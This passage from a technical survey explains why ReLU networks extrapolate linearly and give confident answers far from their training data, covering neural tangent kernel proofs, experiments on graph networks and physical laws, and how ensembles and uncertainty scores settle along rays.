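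These factors are small. With ten classes, 99.9 percent confidence requires the top logit to lead by 6.9 if only one other class has non-negligible probability, and by 9.1 if the other nine logits are equal. On MNIST, half the noise images reached that confidence with a factor of 1.5 or less. Networks trained to be uncertain on noise also reached it, though they mostly needed larger factors.

The experiment confirms the theorem's conclusion at modest distances but does not show that the theorem's mechanism causes the result there. A lead of 9 can build up while the ray is still crossing kinks, and the researchers did not check whether the scaled images had reached an outer region. Scaling by 1.5 moves an input by only half its original length, so many of the MNIST images quite possibly had not reached one.

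### Back inside the image box

The scaled noise images are not valid images, because some of their pixel values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. To test whether the classifiers are also overconfident on valid images, Hein and colleagues projected the scaled images back into this range by setting every value above 1 to 1. The classifiers still gave more than 95 percent confidence to nearly all of the resulting images, as the last column of the table shows.

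So networks do give confident answers to some valid but meaningless images, and scaling is an easy way to find such images. But the theorem does not explain this confidence, because a projected image is no longer on the ray and its distance from the data is bounded.

Projection also makes the 10,000 noise images more alike, and at a large enough factor they all become completely white. At the median factor for SVHN, 96 percent of the values are at their maximum, as are about 90 percent for the two sets of small photographs. The last column therefore mostly shows how these three classifiers respond to nearly white images with a few darker specks. The MNIST images are more varied, since only about a third of their values are at the maximum and the rest still differ from pixel to pixel.

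## How soon linear growth begins: the neural tangent kernel result

Xu and colleagues proved that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network along a ray differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t, where t is the distance along the ray. Their theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, in the idealized limit of infinite width. It depends on how training changes the weights, whereas the ray lemma holds for any weights.

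### Why counting kinks is not enough

The ray lemma guarantees a last kink but doesn't limit how far away it is, and the bound on the number of kinks grows with the number of units. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many kinks on one ray, so neither argument applies to it.

We can work out where the kinks of a random two-layer network lie. A hidden unit with weights w and bias b switches on the ray tv at t = −b/(w·v). Suppose that v has length 1 and that the weights and biases are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Then this ratio has a Cauchy distribution, which is known for its heavy tails, and the share of units that switch beyond a distance T is

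arctan(1/T)/π, or roughly 1/(πT).

About 3.2 percent of the units switch beyond T = 10, and 0.32 percent beyond T = 100. A network with 1,000 units therefore has about three kinks beyond T = 100 on an average ray, and one with a million units has about 3,200. Widening the network pushes the last kink outward without limit, but the share of units that switch beyond a given distance stays the same. If no single unit contributes much to the slope, the slope can become nearly constant long before the last kink. Proving this requires knowing how much each unit contributes after training.

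### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the network's output at x with respect to all its parameters. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the inner product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

It measures how strongly a small training step on the example x′ changes the output at x. Take the squared loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n training examples, and let the steps of gradient descent become infinitesimally small. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes with training time s at the rate

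df(x)/ds = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

In an ordinary network, K changes during training too, which makes this equation hard to solve. As the width goes to infinity, with a suitable scaling of the random initial weights, K tends to a fixed function that no longer depends on the random draw, and it stays constant throughout training. A network in this limit is in the "NTK regime". The equation is then linear. The errors on the training examples decay to zero, and the output at x ends at

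f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)H⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the network's function before training (not the bias-free network of earlier sections), and f₀(X) is the vector of its outputs at the training inputs. The row vector k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training input, H is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and y is the vector of labels. H is invertible if no two training inputs are parallel. The biases enter through a constant 1 appended to every input, so distinct inputs are never parallel.

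The initial function is random with mean zero. Averaged over initializations, the trained network is therefore

f(x) = k(x)H⁻¹y = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with α = H⁻¹y.

This is kernel regression, and Xu and colleagues analyse the resulting function. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) state in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that this function describes only the average over random initializations. A single trained network also keeps a random remainder from its initialization. In a ReLU network, this remainder generally also grows in proportion to distance, so two networks that fit the same data can have different slopes far from it.

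The coefficients αᵢ do not depend on x, so the average prediction far from the data depends only on how K(x, xᵢ) changes as x moves away.

### The features of a two-layer network

Write x̂ = [x|1] for the input with the constant 1 appended, so that a unit's bias becomes the last entry of its weight vector w. The network is then a sum of terms a·max(0, w·x̂), one for each hidden unit, where a is the unit's outgoing weight. Let I(x) be 1 if the unit is on at x and 0 if it is off. The derivative with respect to a is (w·x̂)I(x), and the derivative with respect to w is a·x̂·I(x). At infinite width, the sum over units becomes an average E over Gaussian vectors w. Up to a constant factor,

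K(x, x′) = E[(x̂·x̂′) I(x)I(x′)] + E[(w·x̂)(w·x̂′) I(x)I(x′)].

Every w therefore supplies two features of an input, the vector x̂·I(x) and the number (w·x̂)I(x), and the kernel is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists. Putting this into the kernel regression formula gives the learned function in terms of the features:

f(x) = E[(β·x̂ + γ(w·x̂)) I(x)],

where β = Σᵢ αᵢx̂ᵢI(xᵢ) and γ = Σᵢ αᵢ(w·x̂ᵢ)I(xᵢ). Both coefficients depend on w.

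Among all coefficients that fit the training data, these have the smallest sum of squares, because they are a linear combination of the training inputs' feature lists. Any other coefficients that fit differ from these by a vector orthogonal to all those lists. Adding that vector leaves the training outputs unchanged and increases the sum of squares.

The proof uses these formulas only to bound β and γ. For every w, the length of β is at most Σᵢ|αᵢ|‖x̂ᵢ‖, and γ is at most that sum times ‖w‖. Training therefore cannot give a disproportionately large influence to a unit whose kink lies far out.

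### Proof of the rate

The theorem concerns the average slope between the points tv and (t + h)v, where v has length 1. For every direction v there is a number m, the final slope, such that

|(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h − m| < ε

for every h > 0, once t is larger than a constant divided by ε. The constant depends on the training data and on v.

Write x̂₀ and x̂₁ for the two points with the constant 1 appended, and I₀ and I₁ for a unit's state at each. A feature can change between the points because the input moves or because the unit switches. The following identity separates these effects:

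x̂₁I₁ − x̂₀I₀ = (x̂₁ − x̂₀)I₀ + x̂₁(I₁ − I₀).

The difference x̂₁ − x̂₀ is h[v|0], since the appended 1 cancels. Applying the identity to both kinds of feature and dividing by h splits the average slope into four terms.

| | From the features x̂·I | From the features (w·x̂)I |
|---|---|---|
| Steady terms (units on at tv) | E[β·[v\|0] I₀] | E[γ(w·[v\|0]) I₀] |
| Switching terms (units that change state) | E[β·x̂₁(I₁ − I₀)]/h | E[γ(w·x̂₁)(I₁ − I₀)]/h |

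Consider the steady terms. Infinitely far along the ray, a unit is on if w·[v|0] is positive, because its bias no longer matters. Its state at tv differs from this final state only if w has a positive inner product with one of the vectors [tv|1] and [v|0] and a negative one with the other. The angle between these two vectors is arctan(1/t). A random w separates two vectors in this way with probability equal to their angle divided by π, which here is less than 1/(πt). This is the share of units with a kink still ahead of them. Since the coefficients are bounded, replacing every unit's state by its final state changes the steady terms by at most a constant divided by t. (The factors of w in the second column do no harm, because the length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction.)

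Only units that change state between tv and (t + h)v contribute to the switching terms. The angle between x̂₀ and x̂₁ is at most h/(t(t + h)), so the share of such units is at most h/(πt(t + h)). These units multiply the vector x̂₁/h, whose length is about (t + h)/h. The product of this share and this length is of order 1/t, so the switching terms vanish at that rate.

What remains is the final slope,

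m = E[(β·[v|0] + γ(w·[v|0])) I∞],

where I∞ is the unit's final state. This is the formula for the learned function with [v|0] in place of x̂. In other words, the final slope is the output at v once we replace the appended 1 by 0 and so remove the biases. Finite networks obey the same rule.

### A single training point

With one input variable and a single training example, x = 1 with label 1, the kernel regression formula reduces to f(x) = K(x, 1)/K(1, 1), which we can evaluate by hand.

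Both averages in the kernel have closed forms. If θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′, a random unit is on at both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), the share of directions that lie in both half-spaces. The second average is ‖x̂‖‖x̂′‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π). Their sum, after dropping the common factor 1/(2π), is

K(x, x′) = 2(x̂·x̂′)(π − θ) + ‖x̂‖‖x̂′‖ sin θ.

Here x̂ = (x, 1) and x̂′ = (1, 1). Their inner product is x + 1, and ‖x̂‖‖x̂′‖ sin θ is the area of the parallelogram they span, |x − 1|. At the training point itself θ is zero and K(1, 1) = 4π. The learned function is

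f(x) = (2(x + 1)(π − θ) + |x − 1|)/(4π).

Far to the right, x̂ points almost along (1, 0), so θ tends to π/4 and the slope tends to 3/8 + 1/(4π), about 0.455. Far to the left, θ tends to 3π/4, and the output changes by −1/8 + 1/(4π), about −0.045, per unit of distance. The slopes differ so much because three quarters of the units that are on at the training point stay on far to the right, but only one quarter do far to the left.

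| Distance from the origin | Slope to the right | Slope to the left, per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4329 | −0.0874 |
| 5 | 0.4493 | −0.0524 |
| 10 | 0.4531 | −0.0471 |
| 100 | 0.4546 | −0.0454 |
| Limit | 0.4546 | −0.0454 |

At distance 10, the slope is within 0.4 percent of its limit on the right and within 4 percent on the left. We can check the figure for the right from the outputs, since f(10) is 5.016 and f(11) is 5.469, a rise of 0.453. At distance 2, the slope on the left is still almost twice its limit. The function has a kink at the training point and curves slightly everywhere else, so it never becomes exactly affine. At infinite width, the slope along a ray approaches a limit, but the function need not have a last kink followed by a straight line.

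The slope also converges faster than the 1/t rate the theorem guarantees. On the right, its difference from the limit falls from about 0.0015 at distance 10 to about 0.000016 at distance 100. The error is about a hundred times smaller at ten times the distance, so it shrinks like 1/t².

The same is true for any fixed training set. Let F be the learned function, written as a function of the extended input, so that f(x) = F([x|1]). Both kinds of feature are positively homogeneous, so F is too, and

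f(tv) = F([tv|1]) = t·F([v|1/t]).

F is smooth except where the extended input is parallel to a training input's, and [v|0] is never parallel to [xᵢ|1]. We can therefore expand F([v|1/t]) in powers of 1/t as m + c₁/t + c₂/t² + …, which gives

f(tv) = mt + c₁ + c₂/t + …

The slope is then m − c₂/t² plus smaller terms. In the four-term proof, the steady terms and the switching terms each have an error of order 1/t, but these errors cancel. Bounding each term separately would therefore give only an error bound of order 1/t.

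### Straight-line fits on finite networks

Xu and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave this way by training them on four kinds of function: quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and the sum of the inputs' absolute values. Each function had 1, 2 or 8 inputs, and the 20,000 training examples came from a cube or a sphere around the origin. The networks had two or four layers of 64, 128 or 512 units. They also varied the initialization, learning rate, batch size and optimizer, for more than 2,000 combinations in all.

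For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions from the origin. Along each one they recorded about 100 outputs, starting at the edge of the training region and ending ten times the region's radius r beyond it. They then fitted a straight line to these outputs and computed R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for. More than 96 percent of the values were above 0.99. (The main text of the paper says "always", but the appendix gives the lower figure.)

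These networks were finite, some had four layers, and their training used ordinary step sizes and weight decay, so straight-line behaviour does not depend on the idealized conditions of the theorem. Xu and colleagues also conclude that along most directions the function becomes linear immediately outside the training data, but a high R² is not enough to establish that. Suppose an output stays flat from the edge of the data to a distance r beyond it and then rises at a constant rate until 10r. A straight line fitted to it has an R² of about 0.997, so this output passes the test despite a kink well outside the data. Even a parabola, y = x² from r to 11r, has an R² of about 0.96. The results do show that the networks did not continue the quadratics they had learned. They also suggest that most of the bending ends soon, within one or two radii of the edge.

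The appendix also gives the formula for these networks without bias terms, but the networks presumably had biases. Without them, the output along any ray from the origin would be exactly proportional to distance. The networks then could not have fitted a quadratic inside the training region, and the test would have been trivial because every R² value would have been 1.

Ziomek and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller experiment. They trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random initializations each. Beyond the training data, the networks typically continued in a straight line, following the trend at the data's edge.

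### How much the assumptions matter

Xu and colleagues measure distance along rays from the origin, but their result also holds for rays from any other point. On a ray from x0 in direction v, the extended input is [x0 + tv|1], and its angle to [v|0] still shrinks like 1/t. The final slope is the same, though the constant in the bound grows with the length of x0.

The NTK regime is a much stronger assumption: each hidden unit's weights barely move, so the kinks stay almost where the random initialization put them, and training only adjusts how the units combine. The share of units with a kink beyond t, arctan(1/t)/π, comes from that Gaussian initialization. In a network of ordinary width, training can move the weights substantially, and the kinks with them, and the theorem does not determine where the kinks end up. However, the slope can almost settle before a late kink, as it does in Ebrahim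 and colleagues' trained network.

Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes squared loss, so it does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy. When a network can separate the classes perfectly, scaling up all the logits always lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so training has no finite end point and the kernel regression formula does not apply. The ray lemma and the confidence theorem still hold for such a classifier, but we cannot use Xu and colleagues' theorem to determine how soon its logits start to grow linearly.

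The theorem shows that the slope converges, but whether it converges to the right value depends on the true function and on which directions the training data cover.

### Deeper networks

Xu and colleagues prove their rate for two layers and say that the technique could potentially extend to more. Ziomek and colleagues proved a weaker result for fully connected networks of any depth. If the activation is positively homogeneous of degree n and the network applies it in L successive layers, then

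K(tx, x′)/t^(n^L)

tends to a finite limit as t grows. ReLU has degree n = 1, so its kernel grows in proportion to t at every depth. The square of ReLU has degree 2, and with three hidden layers its kernel can grow like t⁸.

The average prediction is a fixed combination of kernel values, so in a deep ReLU network f(tv)/t also tends to a limit. This does not imply that the slope converges. For example, (t + sin t)/t tends to 1, but the slope of t + sin t keeps oscillating between 0 and 2. The result also gives no rate of convergence, so the evidence on how soon the slope settles in deep networks is experimental.

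Ziomek and colleagues use this growth to prove that, for every such architecture, some finite training set leads to unbounded average outputs. They contrast this with layer normalization, which keeps the average output bounded. Their proof uses training inputs that all have positive inner products with one another, because the limit of the kernel is positive for such pairs. A single example x₁ with a nonzero label y₁ is enough, because the prediction is then y₁K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), which in a ReLU network grows in proportion to distance along the ray from the origin through x₁. The worked example above is the two-layer case.

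The theorem proves only that such training sets exist. Ziomek and colleagues also remark that, without layer normalization, all the functions these networks can learn grow without bound, but there are exceptions. With one input variable, a function has only two final slopes, one in each direction, and each is a linear function of the labels. Given three training points, we can therefore choose labels, not all zero, that make both slopes zero, and in a two-layer ReLU network the resulting function stays bounded. A small random change to these labels almost surely makes the output grow without bound again.

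### Data far from the origin

Xu and colleagues' theorem is about inputs far from the origin, but an input near the origin can also be far from the data if the data lie far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed this case by moving the whole training set away in one direction and evaluating the trained network near the origin. Kim concludes that the network's function there tends to a quadratic.

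When the training inputs are very far from the origin in the same direction, almost every unit has the same state on all of them. The kernel values between them are then equal to leading order, which makes the matrix H nearly singular, so Kim adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to invert it. The coefficients of the learned function stop depending on a unit's bias. Kim therefore argues that the first and second derivatives near the origin can be nonzero but all higher ones vanish.

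A single distant example supports only part of this. Put the training point at x = M with label M, and let M go to infinity. The kernel formula gives

f(x) → (1 + πx + 2x·arctan x)/(2π).

Near zero, 2x·arctan x equals 2x² − (2/3)x⁴ plus smaller terms. The function is therefore quadratic to leading order, but its fourth derivative at the origin is not zero, so the claim about higher derivatives is too strong. At x = 1, the exact term is 1.57, while the quadratic approximation gives 2. Over a longer range, the function is not quadratic, because its slope tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, with a smooth bend in between.

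The positions of the kinks explain the bend. Under the Gaussian initialization, half of all units have their kink between −1 and 1, however far away the data are. If the data are far from the origin, the function is therefore almost straight between the data and the origin, bends near the origin, where the kinks are concentrated, and is almost straight again on the other side. Subtracting the mean from each input, a common practice, avoids this because it centers the data on the origin, so moving away from the data also means moving away from the origin. Without this step, a very wide network trained on calendar years from 2005 to 2015 would extend its trend backward in an almost straight line for most of two thousand years and bend only near the year 0.

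## When linear extrapolation gives the right answer

A ReLU network's linear extrapolation is correct if the true function also continues in a straight line with the same slope. Far from the data, the network's slope depends only on direction, so the true function must become affine along every ray, with equal slopes on parallel rays. Linear functions and the sum of the inputs' absolute values meet this requirement, but squares, square roots and cosines do not. Even when the true function is suitable, the network must still learn the right slope in every direction from its training data.

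### Which targets the networks could continue

Xu and colleagues measured the extrapolation error of trained ReLU networks on linear functions and on the four kinds of function from their straight-line test. The networks extrapolated linear functions well across many choices of width, depth and learning rate, but they failed on quadratics, sums of cosines and sums of square roots.

With the square root, such a failure can go unnoticed at first. If a network learns √x up to x = 4 and then continues along the tangent, it predicts 3 at x = 8, where the true value is 2.83. At x = 100 it predicts 26, but the true value is 10.

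The networks succeeded on the sum of absolute values with some settings and failed with others. This function is linear along every ray from the origin, but it has a different formula for each combination of input signs, so eight inputs give 256 formulas. The network has to get the slopes right in all of them, which is probably why the settings mattered more than they did for a linear function.

### Fixing a linear target with 2d examples

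Suppose the target is g(x) = β·x, where x has d coordinates, and the training set consists of d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained on these 2d examples with squared loss in the NTK regime learns β·x exactly for every x.

A short calculation shows why the negatives matter. Without biases, the kernel from the previous section is

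K(x, x′) = 2(x·x′)(π − θ) + ‖x‖‖x′‖ sin θ,

where θ is the angle between x and x′. Replacing x′ by −x′ flips the sign of x·x′ and turns θ into π − θ. Subtracting the two versions gives

K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) = 2π(x·x′).

Everything curved cancels. The labels of x′ and −x′ are opposite, so their coefficients in the kernel regression formula are opposite too, and the prediction is a sum of terms that are linear in x. A linear function that is right on d perpendicular inputs is right everywhere. (Any d linearly independent inputs and their negatives would do.)

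Nobody chooses training data this way, so Xu and colleagues also proved a version for random examples. This version requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected set with at least one point in every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. As the number of examples grows, the network's prediction at any x converges in probability to β·x. For a network without biases, this happens because both the network and the target satisfy f(cx) = c·f(x) for positive c, so if the network is correct at one point on a ray from the origin, it is correct along the whole ray.

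Both results are exact only for networks without biases. With the Gaussian biases of the previous section, one input, and the two examples g(1) = 1 and g(−1) = −1, the kernel formula gives a final slope of 2π/(4π − 2), about 0.59 instead of 1, and a prediction of 6.4 at x = 10. Adding examples at every point between −1 and 1 raises the final slope only to 0.60. Widening the range raises it much more, to 0.92 with data from −5 to 5 and 0.96 with data from −10 to 10. The slope falls below 1 because some units that are on throughout the data, and help to fit the trend there, switch off further out. Fewer units do this when the data covers a wider range.

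### Missing directions

A network can fail to extrapolate a linear function when its training data miss a direction. For example, a bias-free network with one input, trained on g(x) = x using only positive inputs, learns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Every unit that is on for positive inputs is off for negative ones, so the training examples don't affect the function on the negative side. Ordinary linear regression would recover g from the same data because it must use the same slope on both sides.

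Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of gap in the training data, again with linear targets. In one, the first input was 0.1 in every training example. In the other, the first few inputs were always positive or always negative. The extrapolation error was small when the data covered all directions and much larger when they did not.

These gaps cause problems for different reasons. If an input never varies, its effect cannot be distinguished from that of a constant, so even a linear model with an intercept cannot learn its coefficient. A restriction on signs harms the ReLU network but not a linear model, because the network can bend at zero and the data contain nothing to rule that out.

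Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations may hurt extrapolation in the same way, since they leave some combinations of features out of the training data.

### Representable and observable targets

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two conditions for correct extrapolation. The target function must be representable, meaning that the architecture can express it exactly, and observable, meaning that the training data determine which expressible function it is. For a ReLU network, the representable functions are the piecewise affine ones, and observability requires the training region to contain every kink of the target.

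Their example of successful extrapolation is |x|, which equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and has a single kink at zero. They report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers this function and extrapolates with essentially no error.

Their example of failure is a sawtooth with fifty teeth, only three of which appear in the training data. The network can represent all fifty, but nothing in the data indicates where the other kinks are. If each tooth rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1 and falls back to 0 with slope −1, the three visible teeth end at x = 6. A network that continues the last falling edge outputs −94 at x = 100, where the fiftieth tooth ends and the true value is 0.

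With several inputs, the condition on kinks becomes a requirement that the training data include part of every linear piece that extends to infinity. The data can't always include every kink in full. For example, the kinks of |x₁| + |x₂| run along both axes to infinity, so no bounded training region contains them all. Training data in all directions from the origin do include part of each of this function's pieces.

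Meeting both conditions does not guarantee correct extrapolation, because many ReLU networks agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. A ReLU network can represent g(x) = x, which has no kinks that could fall outside the training data, yet the networks in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* failed on it outside their training range. Training also has to select the right function, and the kernel calculation with biases shows that it may not.

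The conditions are too strict in another respect. For many purposes, a target only needs to become nearly affine within the training range, although Rocha and colleagues conclude that deep learning fails to extrapolate any mechanism that is not piecewise affine. For example, √(1 + x²) is smooth everywhere rather than piecewise affine, but it approaches |x| for large x. Continuing its tangent from x = 10 gives 99.6 at x = 100, an error of 0.4 percent. The absolute error keeps growing, but the relative error never exceeds about half a percent.

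### Leaving only a linear step to learn

If a target is not affine, its nonlinear part can be built into the architecture or the inputs so that the ReLU network has an easier function to learn. Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment, and use it to explain why graph neural networks sometimes extrapolate well on highly nonlinear tasks.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates the lists in rounds. In each round, a small ReLU network processes a node's numbers together with those of each neighbour, and an aggregation step, commonly a sum, combines the results. If the task needs one answer for the whole graph, a final readout step combines the lists from all the nodes.

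Consider finding the shortest path from a starting node. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats the update

dₖ(u) = min over v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)],

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If the graph network aggregates with a minimum, its ReLU part only has to learn to add two numbers. If it aggregates with a sum, the ReLU part has to produce values whose sum equals a minimum, which requires a nonlinear function.

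Finding the maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours that any node has, is similar. Summing over each node's neighbours counts them, and taking the maximum in the readout then gives the largest count. A sum in the readout is a poor match because placing ten copies of a graph side by side multiplies the sum by ten but does not change the maximum degree. Xu and colleagues proved that networks using sums throughout do not extrapolate well on this task.

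Their third task was the n-body problem, in which the network predicts the velocities of objects moving under gravity one time step ahead. The acceleration of object u is proportional to the sum, over the other objects v, of

m_v(x_v − x_u)/‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m is mass and x is position. One version of the network received only masses, positions and velocities. The other also received this expression for every pair of objects. It adds no information, but it leaves only sums and multiplication by constants to learn.

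The mean absolute percentage errors were as follows.

| Task | Design | Conditions as in training | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | Sum | 6.5 | 70.6 |
| Maximum degree | Maximum | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path | Sum | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| Shortest path | Minimum | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| n-body | Original inputs | 1.2 | 11.0 for new distances, 6.3 for new masses |
| n-body | With the pairwise expression | 0.7 | 1.5 for new distances, 1.1 for new masses |

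The better design makes a modest difference under familiar conditions and a very large one outside them, so an ordinary test set would understate its value. The improvement also depends on knowing the answer's form beforehand. In the n-body task, the researchers supplied the inverse-square law. Rocha and colleagues likewise object that built-in structure in general works only where the designer has chosen the right one.

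A network with the right architecture still needs suitable training graphs to extrapolate well. When the readout took a maximum, the error in predicting maximum degree was at most 0.1 percent after training on general random graphs, trees, complete graphs (in which every pair of nodes is joined) or expanders (which are sparse but well connected). The error was 6.4 percent after training on cycles, 11.0 percent on ladders, 12.5 percent on graphs in which every node has four neighbours, and 94.5 percent on simple paths. Within each of these last four families, all graphs have the same maximum degree, so the training data contained only one correct answer.

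A theorem by Xu and colleagues guarantees success in this case if four quantities vary independently enough across the training graphs to span four dimensions: the maximum degree, the minimum degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. Complete graphs violate this condition because their maximum and minimum degrees are always equal, but training on them worked. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and variation in the degree itself may matter most.

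For shortest paths, the error was 0.0 percent after training on general graphs, 8.9 percent on complete graphs, 19.3 percent on trees and 33.6 percent on simple paths. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so training on trees includes no examples with both a longer and a shorter route. Xu and colleagues think that very sparse and very dense graphs allow degenerate solutions, which fit the training data without computing shortest paths in general.

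### Physical laws

Most physical laws are curved in their usual variables, though a change of variables can straighten some of them. The gravitational force F = Cm₁m₂/r² becomes

log F = log C + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r,

which is affine in the logarithms. A ReLU network that receives and predicts logarithms can therefore represent any power law exactly.

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) offer a more general explanation of why physical formulas extrapolate better than networks. They argue that networks repeat one kind of building block and so lack "structural variability", which they measure by the differential equations the blocks satisfy. Their main proposition is that for any model without this variability, some smooth function fits the training data but differs from the model by an arbitrarily large margin.

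The proof covers only models whose building blocks all satisfy the same linear differential equation on a fixed interval. No such equation holds for all the functions that a ReLU or sigmoid network can compute, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function on that interval. The proposition therefore does not explain why networks extrapolate badly, but the ray lemma does for ReLU networks and curved targets.

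Dakhmouche and Gorji's experiment is more encouraging than the proof. They replaced a standard sigmoid network with a combination of smaller sigmoid networks of different depths. Mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. On electricity data, it fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecasting window and only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. A sum of sigmoid networks still levels off eventually, so the gain on the sine wave cannot last at larger distances.

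A harder test is to predict a phase of matter that the training data do not include. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of a transition in each of five physical systems. On four of them, polynomial and kernel regression had errors of at most 0.048 times the variance of the true values, compared with 0.11 to 0.32 times for standard neural networks with smooth activations. Theory suggests that a low-degree polynomial describes many such systems near the transition, so the successful methods had suitable assumptions built in.

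Wei and colleagues attribute the networks' failure to a non-affine change between the phases, which a straight or constant continuation cannot follow. For ReLU networks, at least, this is not quite the right diagnosis. A simple model of a magnet has the free energy

f(T, m) = (T − 1)m² + m⁴,

where T is temperature and m is magnetization. For each fixed m, this is exactly affine in T. Above T = 1 it has one minimum, at m = 0, and below T = 1 it has two. The new phase appears without any bend in the temperature direction.

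A ReLU network cannot continue this function indefinitely because the function's slope in T is m², which differs between parallel rays. Past its last kinks, the network has the same slope in T for every m. The energy differences between magnetizations then stop changing with temperature, so if there was a single minimum at that point, a second one never appears.

In the fifth system, a layer of fluid heated from below, the neural network had the lowest error, 0.018 against 0.032 for polynomials. The training data came from strong heating, which makes the fluid circulate. Under weak heating the fluid is still, and its temperature falls in a straight line with height, regardless of the heating strength. The network used tanh, so its predictions levelled off and also became almost independent of the heating. It still misplaced the transition between still and circulating fluid by 10.8 percent,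 compared with 2.1 to 5.0 percent for the other methods.

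## What averaging over many networks can and cannot repair

Averaging the predictions of several ReLU networks removes certainty far from the data only where the networks disagree about the class. A Gaussian distribution over one network's weights has a similar effect, keeping confidence below 1 along each ray, but the limit can still be 0.99. For K classes, the limit falls to 1/K in every direction only if the variance of the logits grows faster than the square of the distance, and no finite set of ReLU units can produce that growth.

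### An ensemble ends in a vote

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, usually with the same training data but different random initial weights. It averages its members' softmax probabilities to make a prediction. Along almost every ray, each member's probability tends to 1 for one class, the one with the largest output in that member's bias-free network. The ensemble's probability for a class therefore tends to the share of members whose probability for that class tends to 1. In an ensemble of five, confidence tends to 1 if all the members converge on the same class, and to 0.6 if only three do.

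Small ensembles cannot reach uniform confidence even when their members disagree as much as possible. Five members cannot split evenly between two classes, so their limiting confidence is at least 0.6. With ten classes, the lowest possible limit is 0.2, twice the uniform value.

If each member picked one of two classes by a coin toss, five members would be unanimous in one case out of 16, and the ensemble's limiting confidence would average 0.69. Real members agree more often because they are trained on the same data. In the infinite-width theory, a member's slope in a given direction is the sum of a part g, which training determines and all members share, and a random remainder from the initialization. If the remainder is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, a member favours the positive class with probability Φ(g/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard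 Gaussian. This probability is 0.84 when g equals s and 0.9987 when g is three times s. In directions where the training data produce a strong trend, even a very large ensemble therefore becomes almost certain.

Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities makes overconfidence worse. The average of several ReLU networks' outputs is the output of one wider ReLU network, so the confidence theorem applies to it and confidence tends to 1 even where the members disagree. In regression, an ensemble's average prediction still continues in a straight line for the same reason. The ensemble can add an error bar to that line, but averaging cannot make it follow a curved target.

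### Uncertainty scores that stop changing

Ulmer and Cinà proved that four common uncertainty scores settle at fixed values when one input feature grows and the others stay the same. Their theorem covers ensembles as well as variational methods, which learn a distribution over weights and average the predictions of networks drawn from it. (Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results, is one example.) The four scores are:

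- confidence, the largest averaged probability;
- class variance, the variance of a class's probability across members, averaged over the classes;
- predictive entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ for the averaged probabilities pₖ;
- mutual information, the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual members, which is meant to isolate disagreement between them.

The theorem assumes that the matrix V has no zero entries in the region where each member's ray ends. It does not give the scores' limits, but the votes determine them. For five members and two classes, the limits are as follows.

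| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each member's entropy tends to zero, so the last two columns are the same. When all members predict the same class, all four scores indicate no uncertainty, so switching between them does not help.

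Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A fixed score fails when the members agree, but it can be appropriate when they disagree. For example, a 3-to-2 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, as it should for an input far from the data.

The requirement that V have no zeros is also not quite the right condition. The proof shows that the gradient of each score with respect to the input tends to zero, but this requirement is not enough to guarantee that. For example, the logits x + y and x + 2y give a V without zeros, but they differ by y however large x becomes, so the probabilities keep responding to changes in y. The gradient does vanish if each member has a unique largest slope. The scores settle along a ray without any condition on V, because the gap between any two of a member's logits eventually either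 stays constant or grows without bound, and the softmax has a limit in both cases.

In Ulmer and Cinà's half-moon plots, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty, as the single network did. These areas were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages differences between members. This fits the voting account, since members with different decision boundaries divide the region far from the training data into more sectors with different votes.

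### Agreement on wrong answers

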